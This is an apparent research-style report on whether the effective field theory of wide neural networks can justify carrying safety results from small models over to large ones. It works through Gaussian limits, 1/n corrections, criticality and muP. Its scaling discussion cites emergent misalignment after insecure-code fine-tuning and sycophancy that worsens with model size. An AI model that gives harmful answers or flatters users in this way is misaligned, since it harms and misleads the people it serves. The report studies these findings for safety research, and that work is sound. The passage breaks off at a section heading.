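# Can effective field theory of neural networks justify extrapolating safety findings across scale?

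## Safety findings, model scale and what a justified extrapolation needs

Effective field theory of neural networks is a branch of deep learning theory that uses methods from physics to describe a very large network as a simple limiting case plus corrections that shrink as the network gets wider. It bears on AI safety because researchers run most safety experiments on models much smaller than the ones they worry about, since small models are cheaper to train and easier to alter and inspect. These experiments produce safety findings, which are measured results about alignment-relevant behaviour in a particular model, such as a rate of harmful answers or the accuracy of a monitor. If the theory could predict how a finding changes with size, researchers could use experiments on small models to support claims about large ones.

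Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model with 1 billion parameters, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The model then behaves harmfully in 20 of 1,000 trials, or 2%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 1.3% to 3.1%, but it covers only chance variation among trials on the small model, so the team can't use it alone to estimate the rate for a model with 100 billion parameters.

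### What grows when a model grows

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) describes its building block as a unit that takes a weighted sum of incoming signals and responds according to how the sum compares with a threshold. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Width, written n, is the number of units in a layer, and depth, written L, is the number of layers. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit the data. Language models first go through a long pretraining stage, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a large body of text. Post-training then shapes their behaviour, mainly through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning (Halverson, 2026, *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial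 Intelligence*).

"Scale" can refer to width, depth, parameter count, data or compute. A plain network with L layers of n units each has about Ln² weights. A hundredfold increase in parameters could come from making the layers ten times as wide, using a hundred times as many layers, or multiplying both width and depth by about 4.6. Data and compute can also grow, each at its own rate.

Even the parameter count is ambiguous. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 52-layer model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which only 23.4 billion are active at a time. The developers pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which is about 47 tokens per total parameter or about 1,000 per active parameter. They then ran reinforcement learning with more than 100 million rollouts (recorded attempts at a task), a stage that a small research model may lack.

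A claim about "larger models" is therefore incomplete without the scaling path, which is the full rule for how width, depth, data, training length, learning rates and post-training change as a model grows. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) uses a simple path that sets the width to 64 times the depth, so their ratio stays fixed. A correction that shrinks with width at fixed depth need not shrink along that path. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, specify a path in more detail. They hold the number of training tokens per parameter fixed and lower both the peak learning rate and the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps.

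Models in a published family often differ in more than size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the family's lightweight models were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate larger ones. Yet *aiXamine* (2026), a safety evaluation, compares sizes within Qwen3 and two other families, assuming that members of a family share architecture and post-training and differ only in size. It reports a plateau at around 4 billion parameters. The assumption looks doubtful for Qwen3, and some of that plateau may come from differences in training. The evaluation's main conclusion is that alignment strategy, more than scale alone, determines a model's safety profile.

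Real experiments have produced a similar case to the hypothetical one. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, to write insecure code, then checked whether the models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Only two did so consistently across both random seeds, one with 235 billion parameters and the other with 671 billion. Earlier work by Dickson and colleagues on models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters had found no significant trend, and its estimate was in the direction of larger models being less misaligned. A team that tested only models in that range would have had no warning. However, two models are weak evidence for a threshold, and the twelve came from four families with different training recipes.

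The rate of misalignment depended on training length as well as model size. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared.

### Pressure without molecules

An effective theory is a simplified description meant to predict chosen measurable quantities, called observables. It keeps only the few quantities that determine those observables and includes an estimate of the error from dropping the rest.

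Gas pressure is the standard example. The ideal gas law, PV = NkT, gives the pressure P from the volume V, the number of molecules N, the temperature T and a constant k. It does not require tracking individual molecules, of which a litre of air holds more than 10²². Physicists derive the law in a limit of infinitely many particles, yet it describes real, finite parcels of gas, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out. Its errors are also understood. Random fluctuations in the pressure have a relative size of about 1/√N, or around one part in a hundred billion for a litre of air. Forces between molecules add corrections that grow with density, so an engineer knows beforehand that the law will be accurate for a thin gas and inaccurate for one about to condense. The law cannot predict when a particular molecule will hit a particular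 spot on the wall.

Many theorists hope that networks work the same way. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large models. They add that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

### Why a very wide random network has Gaussian outputs

The best-understood part of the analogy concerns networks that have not yet learned anything. Halverson's lectures give the argument for a network with one hidden layer:

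φ(x) = (1/√n) · [w₁σ(u₁·x) + w₂σ(u₂·x) + … + wₙσ(uₙ·x)]

Here x is the input, uᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, σ is the unit's nonlinear response and wᵢ is its outgoing weight. Before training, the computer draws all the weights independently at random, and the outgoing weights have mean zero. For a fixed input, the n terms Xᵢ = wᵢσ(uᵢ·x) are then independent random numbers with the same distribution and mean zero. The output is their sum divided by √n.

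That is the setting of the central limit theorem. Whatever the distribution of a single term, provided its variance is finite, the scaled sum approaches a Gaussian (a bell curve) as n grows. The same holds for the outputs on several inputs taken together. In the limit a single function, the kernel, determines all their statistics:

K(x, y) = E[w²] · E[σ(u·x) σ(u·y)]

E denotes an average over random weights, and the kernel K measures how similar the network's representations of the inputs x and y are. Physicists call a random function with these Gaussian statistics a free field, hence the "field" in the theory's name. In deeper networks, each layer's kernel determines the next layer's, because averages over very many units hardly fluctuate.

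Real networks have finite width, and the same sum shows what that costs. Raise φ to the fourth power and average. Only two kinds of term survive: n terms of the form Xᵢ⁴, and 3n(n−1) terms in which two different units each appear squared. Collecting them gives

E[φ⁴] − 3(E[φ²])² = (1/n) · (E[X⁴] − 3(E[X²])²)

The left side is zero for a Gaussian, so it measures one way in which the output departs from a Gaussian. The bracket on the right does not depend on width, so doubling the width halves this departure. A 1/n correction is a known kind of error whose size is inversely proportional to width. Further corrections, in 1/n² and higher powers, shrink faster as width grows.

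In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between the real and Gaussian distributions as the largest difference in probability for any event. For a single input and any fixed depth, they proved that this gap is at most a constant divided by the width n, and that no faster rate is possible in general. For several inputs at once, using a related measure of distance, they proved only the slower rate 1/√n and conjectured that 1/n also holds.

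All of this describes a network at the start of training. The 2% rate in the hypothetical case belongs to a trained network, whose weights are no longer independent draws. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) treat the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier beyond such idealised limits.

### Fitted trends and derived ones

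Some predictions about an unmeasured model are better supported than others. A team with results at 0.5 billion and 2 billion parameters is interpolating if it predicts a result for 1 billion. The measurements on both sides limit how wrong the prediction can be, as long as the team builds all three models by the same recipe.

Extrapolation by a fitted trend goes past the last measurement. Bu and colleagues fit the final loss (the average prediction error) with

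loss = L* + αCᵝ

where C is training compute, L* is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and α and β come from smaller runs. In one set of fits β was about −0.09, so tenfold more compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor. Combining this formula with the typical shape of a loss curve, they used runs from 1.18 billion to 4.16 billion parameters to forecast the whole training curve of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the forecast was within 0.5% throughout. That is an excellent forecast over a short distance: the target was 1.7 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and the hypothetical case asks for a factor of 100. The scatter of points around a fitted curve also gives no protection if the curve changes shape further out.

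A theory that supplies its own error estimate would also give a reason for the shape of the curve. Suppose a derivation shows that, at fixed depth, an observable q depends on width n as q(n) = q∞ + a/n + b/n² + …, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that q is 0.50 at width 1,000 and 0.45 at width 2,000. If a team ignores the b term and those after it, these two values give a = 100 and q∞ = 0.40. The formula then predicts 0.425 at width 4,000 and 0.41 at width 10,000. The team can check the value at 4,000 before anyone builds the largest network. If the measurement differs slightly from the prediction, the team can solve for b as well and see how much that term matters at 10,000. The derivation holds only for the scaling path it assumed, so it no longer applies if the team also changes the depth or the data.

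### Three conditions, applied to the 2% case

An extrapolation counts as justified here if the extrapolated quantity follows a known trend along the scaling path, and researchers have estimated its error at the target size and tested its link to the behaviour of concern. These three conditions are this report's own standard, not an established test in the field.

The hypothetical team tested only one model size, so it cannot estimate a trend. If the harmful rate follows a power law in parameter count with exponent 0.25, it reaches 6.3% at 100 billion parameters. With exponent −0.25 it falls to 0.6%, and with exponent zero it stays at 2%. All three curves fit the team's single measurement. Published results do not justify assuming a direction either. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists several studies in which sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) worsens with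 size, evidence that calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) improves, and a study in which resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) had no relation to size within families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. For a usable trend, Canale asks for at least five sizes spanning two orders of magnitude, with the same data and recipe throughout. The team has also not stated its scaling path, such as whether the large model would see the same fine-tuning examples or a hundred times as many.

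There is also no error estimate for the target size, since the interval of 1.3% to 3.1% applies to the small model. Even with a good trend, an exponent uncertain by ±0.1 makes the forecast uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction over a hundredfold increase in size, and that assumes the power law continues to hold.

An extrapolation also needs to link the predicted quantity to the behaviour of concern. A rate of 2% depends on the test questions as well as the model. Schreiber and Goldstein recount that in the original study of harmful behaviour after training on insecure code, eight questions that the researchers chose after seeing results gave a rate of 20%, while the 48 questions they had registered in advance gave 6%. A theory's predictions are further removed from the behaviour, since they are typically of a loss, a kernel or an average over random starting weights. Someone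 has to show, at several model sizes, that the predicted quantity changes with the harmful behaviour. The loss forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model does well on trend and error but doesn't establish this link.

So the team can say that this kind of fine-tuning can produce the behaviour in at least one model, which is a good reason to test the larger one. The result doesn't justify estimating the rate at 100 billion parameters, or predicting whether it would rise or fall.

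There are five views on whether and how researchers could extrapolate safety findings more reliably. Some think real networks stay close enough to the Gaussian limit for a series in powers of 1/n to give both the prediction and its error. Others working within the theory argue that internal representations must keep changing in the limit, as they do under the maximal update parametrization (muP), a rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. A third group draws on renormalization, a method from physics that removes fine detail step by step. They hope that only a few properties of a network matter for its large-scale behaviour and that small models can share them. A fourth group would measure the safety quantity itself at many sizes and fit a scaling law to it, with or without a theory of the network. Sceptics doubt that dangerous behaviour varies smoothly with size. If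 it doesn't, a curve through small models could miss it, however carefully the curve was fitted or derived.

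## The view that wide networks are nearly Gaussian with small, computable corrections

Roberts and Yaida, working with the mathematician Boris Hanin, try to extend the Gaussian description from random networks to trained ones. They hold that useful networks are wide enough relative to their depth that the infinite-width limit plus one correction describes them accurately.

### Three problems that disappear at infinite width

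Training moves a network's parameters from random starting values θ to final values θ*. One way to study the trained output is to expand it in a Taylor series around the start. Treating θ as a single number for simplicity,

f(x; θ*) = f + (θ* − θ)f′ + ½(θ* − θ)²f″ + …

where f, f′ and f″ are the output and its derivatives at the starting values. Roberts and Yaida list three problems with using this series. It has infinitely many terms. Every term is random, because the starting weights are, so a theorist needs the joint probability distribution of the output and all its derivatives. And θ* depends on the whole course of training, including the learning algorithm, the data and the particular random start.

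All three problems disappear if the width grows to infinity while the depth stays fixed. The second and higher derivatives stop contributing, leaving only f and f′, which become statistically independent and have simple distributions. Training then follows linear equations with an exact solution, which is the same for different learning algorithms. Across random initializations, the trained outputs are Gaussian, with a mean that depends on the training data.

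The exact solution relies on the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how learning about one input affects the output on another. For inputs x and y it is

H(x, y) = Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ · ∂f(y)/∂θᵢ

with one term for each parameter θᵢ and a factor λᵢ that sets that parameter's relative learning rate. If the output on a training input y is too high by ε, a small training step with overall learning rate η changes the output on x by −η·H(x, y)·ε. In a finite network, H varies from one random start to another and shifts as the weights change. At infinite width it is the same for every start and stays frozen throughout training. For a single training input a with target t, the fully trained output is then

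f*(x) = f(x) + [H(x, a)/H(a, a)] · (t − f(a))

Suppose H(x, a) is half of H(a, a). Training on a that raises the output on a by 1 will also raise the output on x by 0.5. With many training inputs, a matrix calculation replaces this ratio, but the kernel still determines how much training on each input changes the output on others.

In what theorists call the lazy regime, the outputs change during training but the internal features barely change. Each weight shifts only slightly, but these many small shifts add up to a large change in the output. Roberts and Yaida do not think real networks work this way. Practitioners find that the choice of learning algorithm affects the trained network, and that networks of several layers learn new representations of their inputs. The strict limit rules out both, so Roberts and Yaida use it only as a starting point.

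### What the first correction brings back

They write the distribution of trained outputs as a series in 1/n:

p(f*) = p₀(f*) + p₁(f*)/n + p₂(f*)/n² + …

Here p(f*) describes how the trained output varies across random initializations for a given algorithm and dataset, and p₀ is its infinite-width limit. They calculate p₁ and drop the later terms. At this order the second and third derivatives contribute again, while the fourth and higher ones contribute only at order 1/n² or smaller. Units in the same layer become correlated, and the outputs again depend on the learning algorithm.

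Feature learning returns at finite width through a quantity that Roberts and Yaida call the differential of the neural tangent kernel. It combines second derivatives of the output with pairs of first derivatives, and multiplying it by the learning rate and the training error gives the change in H after one training step. The differential is zero at infinite width. At finite width its average over random initializations is still zero to leading order, but it has a correlation of order 1/n with the network's outputs. Roberts and Yaida show that a nonzero differential is enough for the network to learn representations. Feature learning is therefore a small correction in this programme, whereas other theorists want it to survive in the infinite-width limit.

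The corrections are computable in principle, but the number of values needed grows quickly with the size of the dataset. For N inputs, specifying the infinite-width distribution takes a number of values that grows as N². Including the first correction raises this to N⁴, and the next raises it to N⁶. For 1,000 inputs, the limit takes about a million values and the first correction roughly a trillion. Nobody could tabulate these for the trillions of tokens in a pretraining run. For language models, the theory is therefore more useful for predicting how summary quantities change with width and depth than for predicting the answer to a particular prompt.

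### A deep linear network, worked through

The role of depth is easiest to see in a network whose units only add up their inputs. Take L hidden layers of n units each, and draw each weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/n (for the first layer, one divided by the number of inputs). Let q be the average squared signal in a layer. Once the signals in one layer are fixed, each unit in the next layer is an independent Gaussian with variance q. The next layer's average squared signal is therefore

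q_next = q · (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)/n

where g₁ to gₙ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The bracket divided by n has mean 1, so the expected value of q stays the same from layer to layer. Squaring it gives n terms of the form gᵢ⁴, each with mean 3, and n(n − 1) terms of the form gᵢ²gⱼ², each with mean 1. Dividing by n² gives

(3n + n² − n)/n² = 1 + 2/n

The expected value of q² is thus multiplied by 1 + 2/n at every hidden layer. Given the last hidden layer, the output is Gaussian with variance q, so its average fourth power is three times the average of q². Compared with the value for a true Gaussian of the same variance,

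E[f⁴] / (3·E[f²]²) = (1 + 2/n)ᴸ

Roberts and Yaida get the same result with exponent L − 1, because they count the output layer in L. The ratio would be exactly 1 for a Gaussian. To first order in 1/n, it is 1 + 2L/n, where 2L/n is the first correction to the Gaussian limit.

| Width n | Hidden layers L | L/n | Exact ratio | Limit plus first correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
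| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 7.4 | 3.0 |

The last two rows show that width alone does not control the error. Making the network ten times wider does not improve the approximation if the network also becomes ten times deeper, because when both are large, the exact ratio is close to e^(2L/n), which depends only on L/n. The order of the limits also matters, since taking the width to infinity first gives a Gaussian, while taking the depth to infinity first gives a ratio that grows without bound.

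Individual networks also vary around these averages. The logarithm of q is a sum of L small random terms, with mean about −L/n and variance about 2L/n. At n = L = 100, roughly two-thirds of random starts would put q between 0.09 and 1.5 times its initial value, even though the average ratio over all starts is exactly 1. At n = 1,000 and L = 10, the range is 0.86 to 1.14, so one network's squared signal can easily differ from the average by 14% even in this favourable case, where the correction to the fourth power is only 2%.

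### Starting weights and activation functions

The linear example used a weight variance of exactly 1/n. With variance C/n instead, the average squared signal is multiplied by C at each layer. Over 50 layers, C = 1.1 magnifies it about 117 times, and C = 0.9 shrinks it to about half a percent. Choosing starting weights so that signals neither explode nor vanish, here by setting C = 1, is called criticality. The critical variance depends on the activation function, the rule by which a unit responds to its input. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, which halves the average square, so a ReLU network needs weight variance 2/n. For tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the leading value is 1/n. The sigmoid function has no critical setting.

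Criticality keeps the average signal steady, and Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023) found in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* that higher-order statistics need no separate tuning. A single condition prevents all of them from growing exponentially with depth. They showed this by adapting Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations about interacting particles, to finite-width networks at the start of training. The method also reproduced known corrections with much less algebra and gave new results for sixth- and eighth-order statistics. They stress that good behaviour on average is not enough, because each network also has to stay close to the average.

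Even at criticality, fluctuations grow in proportion to depth. Roberts and Yaida find that the leading fourth-order departure from a Gaussian is about νL/n, where ν is 2 for a linear network, 5 for ReLU and 2/3 for tanh. The sixth-order quantity, which enters at the next order, is 12(L/n)² for a linear network and 75(L/n)² for ReLU. A ReLU network with L/n = 0.01 thus has departures of 0.05 and 0.0075, and it is reasonable to stop after the first. At L/n = 0.1 they are 0.5 and 0.75, so the higher-order term is now the larger one. The first correction is trustworthy only when νL/n is small, so an L/n of 0.1 is already too large for ReLU, a common type of network.

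### How deep is too deep

Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes of the ratio r = L/n. As r approaches zero, the Gaussian limit is accurate but the network can't learn features. When r is small but not zero, units interact weakly and the first correction should be enough. When r is much larger than 1, outputs vary greatly between random initializations, so a description of the whole collection of networks is little help in predicting how any one of them behaves. They argue that most practical networks fall in the middle regime, partly because very deep, narrow networks are hard to train.

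To find where the middle regime ends, they look at the last layer of an untrained network and ask how much half of its units reveal about the other half. This mutual information first rises with r and then falls as fluctuations take over. Its maximum gives an estimate of the best ratio:

r* = 4 / [(20 + 3n_out) · ν]

where n_out is the number of outputs. With ten outputs, r* is 0.016 for ReLU and 0.12 for tanh. The formula behaves oddly for language models, though. A model with one output for each of 100,000 possible tokens would have an r* of about 0.000003 with ReLU units, which would make any ordinary language model far too deep. The criterion is a heuristic, applied to one input before training, and it doesn't work as a safety margin for models of this kind.

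Residual connections change the estimate. They add a copy of a layer's input to its output, so that a signal can pass through many layers without much damage. If γ is the strength of the copy, the coefficient for ReLU becomes

ν(γ) = (1 − γ²) · [5(1 − γ²) + 4γ²]

It falls from 5 without residual connections to 2.25 at γ² = 0.5 and 0.41 at γ² = 0.9, which raises r* by a factor of about 12. This fits the practical experience that residual connections make very deep networks trainable. For shallow networks, the same criterion favours leaving them out. The calculation also requires the variance of the new weights to shrink as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1, the usual choice in practice, the only solution to the criticality condition is zero weights, so these networks need another way to keep their signals stable.

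### The extension to transformers

Most of this mathematics concerns multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. Language models are transformers, which also contain attention blocks that mix information between tokens. In *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023) followed signals block by block through a transformer and worked out how large the starting weights should be at each width. They then followed the training signal backwards to find how learning rates should scale, both for plain gradient descent and for AdamW, a widely used training algorithm. They tested these rules by training transformers to classify images and fill in missing stretches of text.

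In their transformers, layer normalization rescales the signals to a standard size before each block. Together with residual connections at γ = 1, this mostly prevents signals from exploding or vanishing, so Dinan and colleagues skipped the criticality analysis. They also left out the finite-width corrections, which they said would have made the work four times as long. This omission matters for extrapolation because their results give the leading behaviour of a wide transformer but not the counterpart of the ReLU coefficient of 5, which one would need to estimate the error at a particular size.

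One can still calculate r for typical shapes. On the scaling path mentioned earlier, the width is 64 times the depth, so r is 1/64, or about 0.016, at every size. This follows the usual practice of counting an attention block and the perceptron block after it as one layer. Dinan and colleagues count them separately, which doubles r to about 0.03. On that count, if each layer of the 52-layer Beam model holds one block of each kind, r would be 0.02 at a width of 5,200 and smaller at any greater width. These values are well below 1, but whether they are small enough depends on the missing coefficient. A coefficient of 1 would make the leading departure 2% or 3%, and a coefficient of 5 would make it 10% to 15%.

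### Later work on finite width

*Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks* (2025) applies the ratio r directly to networks that predict how tightly atomic nuclei hold together, and concludes that the width has to be much larger than the depth. It recommends increasing both together when enlarging such a network, so that r is neither too large for the expansion nor so small that the network is effectively Gaussian.

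Much of the follow-up work goes in the opposite direction, with physicists using random networks to simulate quantum fields. This work is informative here because the right answer is often known independently. In *Optimal Architecture and Fundamental Bounds in Neural Network Field Theory*, Zhang (2026) simulated fields by drawing network parameters at random, which introduces a systematic error of order 1/n. Zhang removed the error by measuring at several finite widths and extrapolating to infinite width, which is the kind of extrapolation the programme is meant to make possible. But the networks were never trained, and the observables were field averages that the theory was built to describe.

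Even in that setting, a factor of 1/n does not guarantee a small correction, because the correction's size also depends on its coefficient. *Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons* (2025) reports that, for the architecture it studied, some of the 1/n terms depended on the cutoff, the finest level of detail in the simulated field, and that no adjustment of the theory's basic parameters could absorb them. The width needed for a given accuracy therefore depends on how much detail the simulation includes. According to the paper, researchers had expected finite-width errors of about 1/n times the correct result. The paper suggests that a different architecture might remove the problem, and Zhang later found a choice of parameters that removes another class of unwanted corrections, those sensitive to very long distances.

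Physicists also disagree about what the corrections mean. *What Neural Network Field Theory Can and Cannot Realise on a Computer* (2026) separates two readings. In the first, the infinite-width limit is the real theory, and the 1/n terms are the error from stopping at a finite width. In the second, each finite width has its own exact theory, and the 1/n terms are interactions between units. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) favours the second reading and warns that treating the corrections as technical errors understates their importance. The mathematics of a given network is the same either way, but the second reading suggests caution in safety work. If feature learning comes from the 1/n terms, a behaviour that depends on learned features may change between a small model and a large one.

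### The best case for extrapolation

The programme's strongest claim for extrapolation is that larger models should be at least as easy to describe as smaller ones, provided r = L/n does not rise. A plain linear network with 10 layers of 1,000 units can be given a hundred times as many weights in three ways. Making it ten times wider lowers r from 0.01 to 0.001, and the fourth-power ratio from the worked example falls from 1.02 to 1.002. The largest term left out of the description is proportional to r², so it becomes a hundred times smaller. Multiplying width and depth by about 4.6 each leaves r at 0.01 and the ratio at 1.02. The description does not improve, but the small network is a good stand-in for the large one because the statistic hardly changes. Making the network a hundred times deeper raises r to 1 and the ratio to 7.4, and the expansion fails. A team that knows how width and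 depth will change can therefore tell beforehand whether the extrapolation is reasonable.

For a limited set of observables, this argument largely meets the first two conditions for a justified extrapolation. In an untrained multilayer perceptron, the kernel and the low-order statistics of the outputs follow a known trend in width and depth, and the next term in the series estimates the error at the target size. For transformers, Dinan and colleagues derive the leading trend but not the error estimate. For trained networks, Roberts and Yaida derive the form of the first correction, but only for a fixed dataset, whereas developers usually give a larger model more data. They say they checked their formulas numerically, but their book doesn't include the plots or any other experimental comparison, so evidence on whether trained networks stay close enough to the limit has to come from elsewhere.

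Even when the theory works, it describes a distribution over random initializations, while a developer releases one network from that distribution. The expansion can estimate how far a typical network strays from the average, but it does not identify the unusual ones. The averages of higher powers of the output also depart from their Gaussian values sooner than those of lower powers. In the linear network, the average of f²ᵐ exceeds its Gaussian value by a factor of about e^(m(m−1)r), so at r = 0.01 the average fourth power is about 2% above its Gaussian value and the average twentieth power is about 2.5 times its Gaussian value. A good approximation for typical outputs may therefore be a poor one for rare outputs.

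The derivation does not supply the remaining condition, a tested link to the behaviour of concern. Suppose the team whose small model gave harmful answers in 2% of trials could calculate the average neural tangent kernel of the 100-billion-parameter model and the spread around that average, both to within 1%. It would then know roughly how strongly a training step on one example changes the output on another. To predict the rate of harmful answers from this, the team would have to measure the kernel between its fine-tuning examples and its test questions in models of several sizes, and show that the rate of harmful answers rises and falls with it.

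## The view that the right limit is one in which features are still learned

In Roberts and Yaida's theory, feature learning is a correction that shrinks as a network widens, so findings that depend on learned features may not carry over from a small model to a much wider one of the same depth. Other theorists attribute this shrinkage to the choice of limit. They scale the starting weights and learning rates differently, so that features change by the same amount at any width.

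In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) showed that the neural tangent kernel limit fits modern practice poorly. They proved that pretraining in that limit is no better than a random start for learning a new task, even if one fine-tunes the whole network. They also trained networks on Word2Vec, an early method for learning representations of words from text. The representations of US cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but in networks that learned features, the two groups separated more clearly as width increased.

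The hypothetical team's 2% finding concerns a pretrained language model, so a limit in which pretraining achieves nothing can't describe it. A kernel may still describe fine-tuning fairly well, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models change almost linearly in their parameters during fine-tuning. But the relevant kernel would be the one that pretraining produced, which a theory of random networks does not provide.

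### One hidden layer, two scaling rules

A network with one hidden layer is enough to see where the features go. Let x be a single number, let all the weights start at around 1 in size, and divide the output by √n:

f(x) = (1/√n) · [w₁σ(u₁x) + … + wₙσ(uₙx)]

If the output is too high by ε, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the incoming weight of unit i by

Δuᵢ = −η · ε · (1/√n) · wᵢσ′(uᵢx)x

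Only the factor 1/√n depends on width, so each unit moves by about 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000. The output still changes by an amount that does not depend on width. Each unit's movement is multiplied by another 1/√n in the output, so each unit contributes about 1/n. The n contributions add up because every unit moves in the direction that reduces the error.

Raising the learning rate doesn't solve the problem. If the learning rate grows in proportion to √n, each unit moves by a fixed amount, but the output changes by about √n in one step. At width n = 10,000, the output overshoots by a factor of about 100.

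The alternative is to divide the output by n and multiply the learning rate by n:

Δuᵢ = −(ηn) · ε · (1/n) · wᵢσ′(uᵢx)x = −η · ε · wᵢσ′(uᵢx)x

The width cancels, so each unit moves by the same amount in a network of any size. The n contributions to the output, each of size 1/n, again add up to a fixed change. Theorists call this mean-field scaling. As a side effect, the untrained output, a sum of n random terms divided by n, is only about 1/√n in size and vanishes in the limit.

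A small network can belong to both families. Suppose a team chooses the constants so that the two rules coincide at width 100, where each unit moves by 0.1. At width 10,000, each unit moves by 0.01 under the first rule and still by 0.1 under the second. The small network's features are a guide to the large network's only under the second rule. The team can't tell from measurements at width 100 which rule the developers will follow, so it has to know the scaling path.

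Yang and Hu proved a general version for deeper networks. They considered every rule that sets starting weights and learning rates by powers of the width, and discarded those under which training diverges or the output never changes. Each remaining rule leads either to a limit in which the network learns features or to one described by a fixed kernel, but never both. The usual default in deep learning software leads to a fixed kernel when the learning rate is low enough for training to remain stable. The theorem assumes that depth and the number of training steps stay fixed as width grows.

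The division is less sharp in real networks. In *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, Karkada (2024) analyses a three-layer linear network in which every layer contributes usefully to learning and signals keep a sensible size. The only remaining choice is how the movement of the hidden representations scales with width, which Karkada calls richness. Behaviour changes smoothly with richness at finite width and abruptly only in the infinite limit. For example, if each unit's movement falls with width n as n^(−0.1), the limit is a fixed kernel, yet the movement is 0.63 at width 100 and still 0.40 at width 10,000. For extrapolation, how fast movement shrinks over the relevant sizes is therefore more informative than which limit the network approaches.

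### The maximal update parametrization

In a deep network, the first layer has a fixed number of inputs, the last has a fixed number of outputs, and the layers between have n of each, so they need different rules. Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrization, or muP, lets the weights in every layer change as much as they can without destabilising training. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, extended it to the training algorithm Adam. For a plain network with d inputs and hidden layers of width n, the settings scale as follows:

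| Weights | Starting variance | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 1/d | grows as n | constant |
| Hidden layers | 1/n | constant | shrinks as 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n² | shrinks as 1/n | shrinks as 1/n |

The standard parametrization uses a variance of 1/n for the output layer and one learning rate throughout. The Adam column is easier to check, because Adam rescales each weight's update to roughly the size of the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A unit in a hidden layer has n incoming weights, and their updates tend to push its input in the same direction, so a learning rate of 1/n changes the input by about 1. A unit in the first layer has d incoming weights, and d doesn't change with width, so its learning rate can stay constant.

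For transformers, muP also changes the scaling of attention, dividing by d where the standard design divides by √d. Attention compares a query and a key, each a list of d numbers, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For random lists the sum is about √d in size, but training makes queries and keys correlated, so the sum can grow in proportion to d.

Developers mainly use muP to transfer learning rates from small models to large ones. It is attractive for extrapolating safety findings because it specifies how to scale models up so that feature learning does not fade as they grow. But muP controls how far the features move, and two models whose features move equally far may still have learned different things.

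### A family that joins the two limits

Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, connected muP to the programme of small corrections. The family has one setting, s, which runs from 0 to 1. Starting from neural tangent scaling, Yaida divides the variance of the output weights by nˢ and multiplies the learning rates of the earlier layers by nˢ. Setting s = 0 leaves the original scaling unchanged, and s = 1 gives muP. The amount of feature learning then depends on

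γ = L / n^(1−s)

At s = 0, γ is L/n, the ratio that controlled the corrections in Roberts and Yaida's theory. At s = 1, γ does not depend on the width. Widening a 10-layer network from 1,000 to 10,000 units lowers γ from 0.01 to 0.001 at s = 0 and from 0.32 to 0.1 at s = ½, but leaves it at 10 at s = 1.

| Setting | How the network grows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| s below 1 | width grows, depth fixed | γ goes to zero and the kernel freezes |
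| s = 0 | L/n fixed | features survive; a series in γ works if γ is small |
| s between 0 and 1 | L/n^(1−s) fixed | features survive; a series in γ works if γ is small |
| s = 1 | width grows, depth fixed | features survive; no short series is enough |

Yaida therefore disputes that muP is the only setting that preserves feature learning in very large networks. The other settings do too if depth grows with width at the right rate. At s = ½, a network that becomes ten times wider has to become about 3.2 times deeper.

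Intermediate values of s also separate the strength of feature learning from the random variation between networks, which depends on L/n whatever the value of s. With 10 layers of 1,000 units, both are 0.01 at s = 0, and any change of shape that strengthens one strengthens the other. At s = ½, feature learning has strength 0.32 while random variation stays around 0.01. This makes intermediate values appealing for extrapolation, because networks could learn substantial features and still resemble one another. The evidence for this is thin. Yaida derived the scaling for plain networks with smooth activation functions, ran no training experiments, and considered it undecided which strategy works better in practice.

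### Following kernels instead of weights

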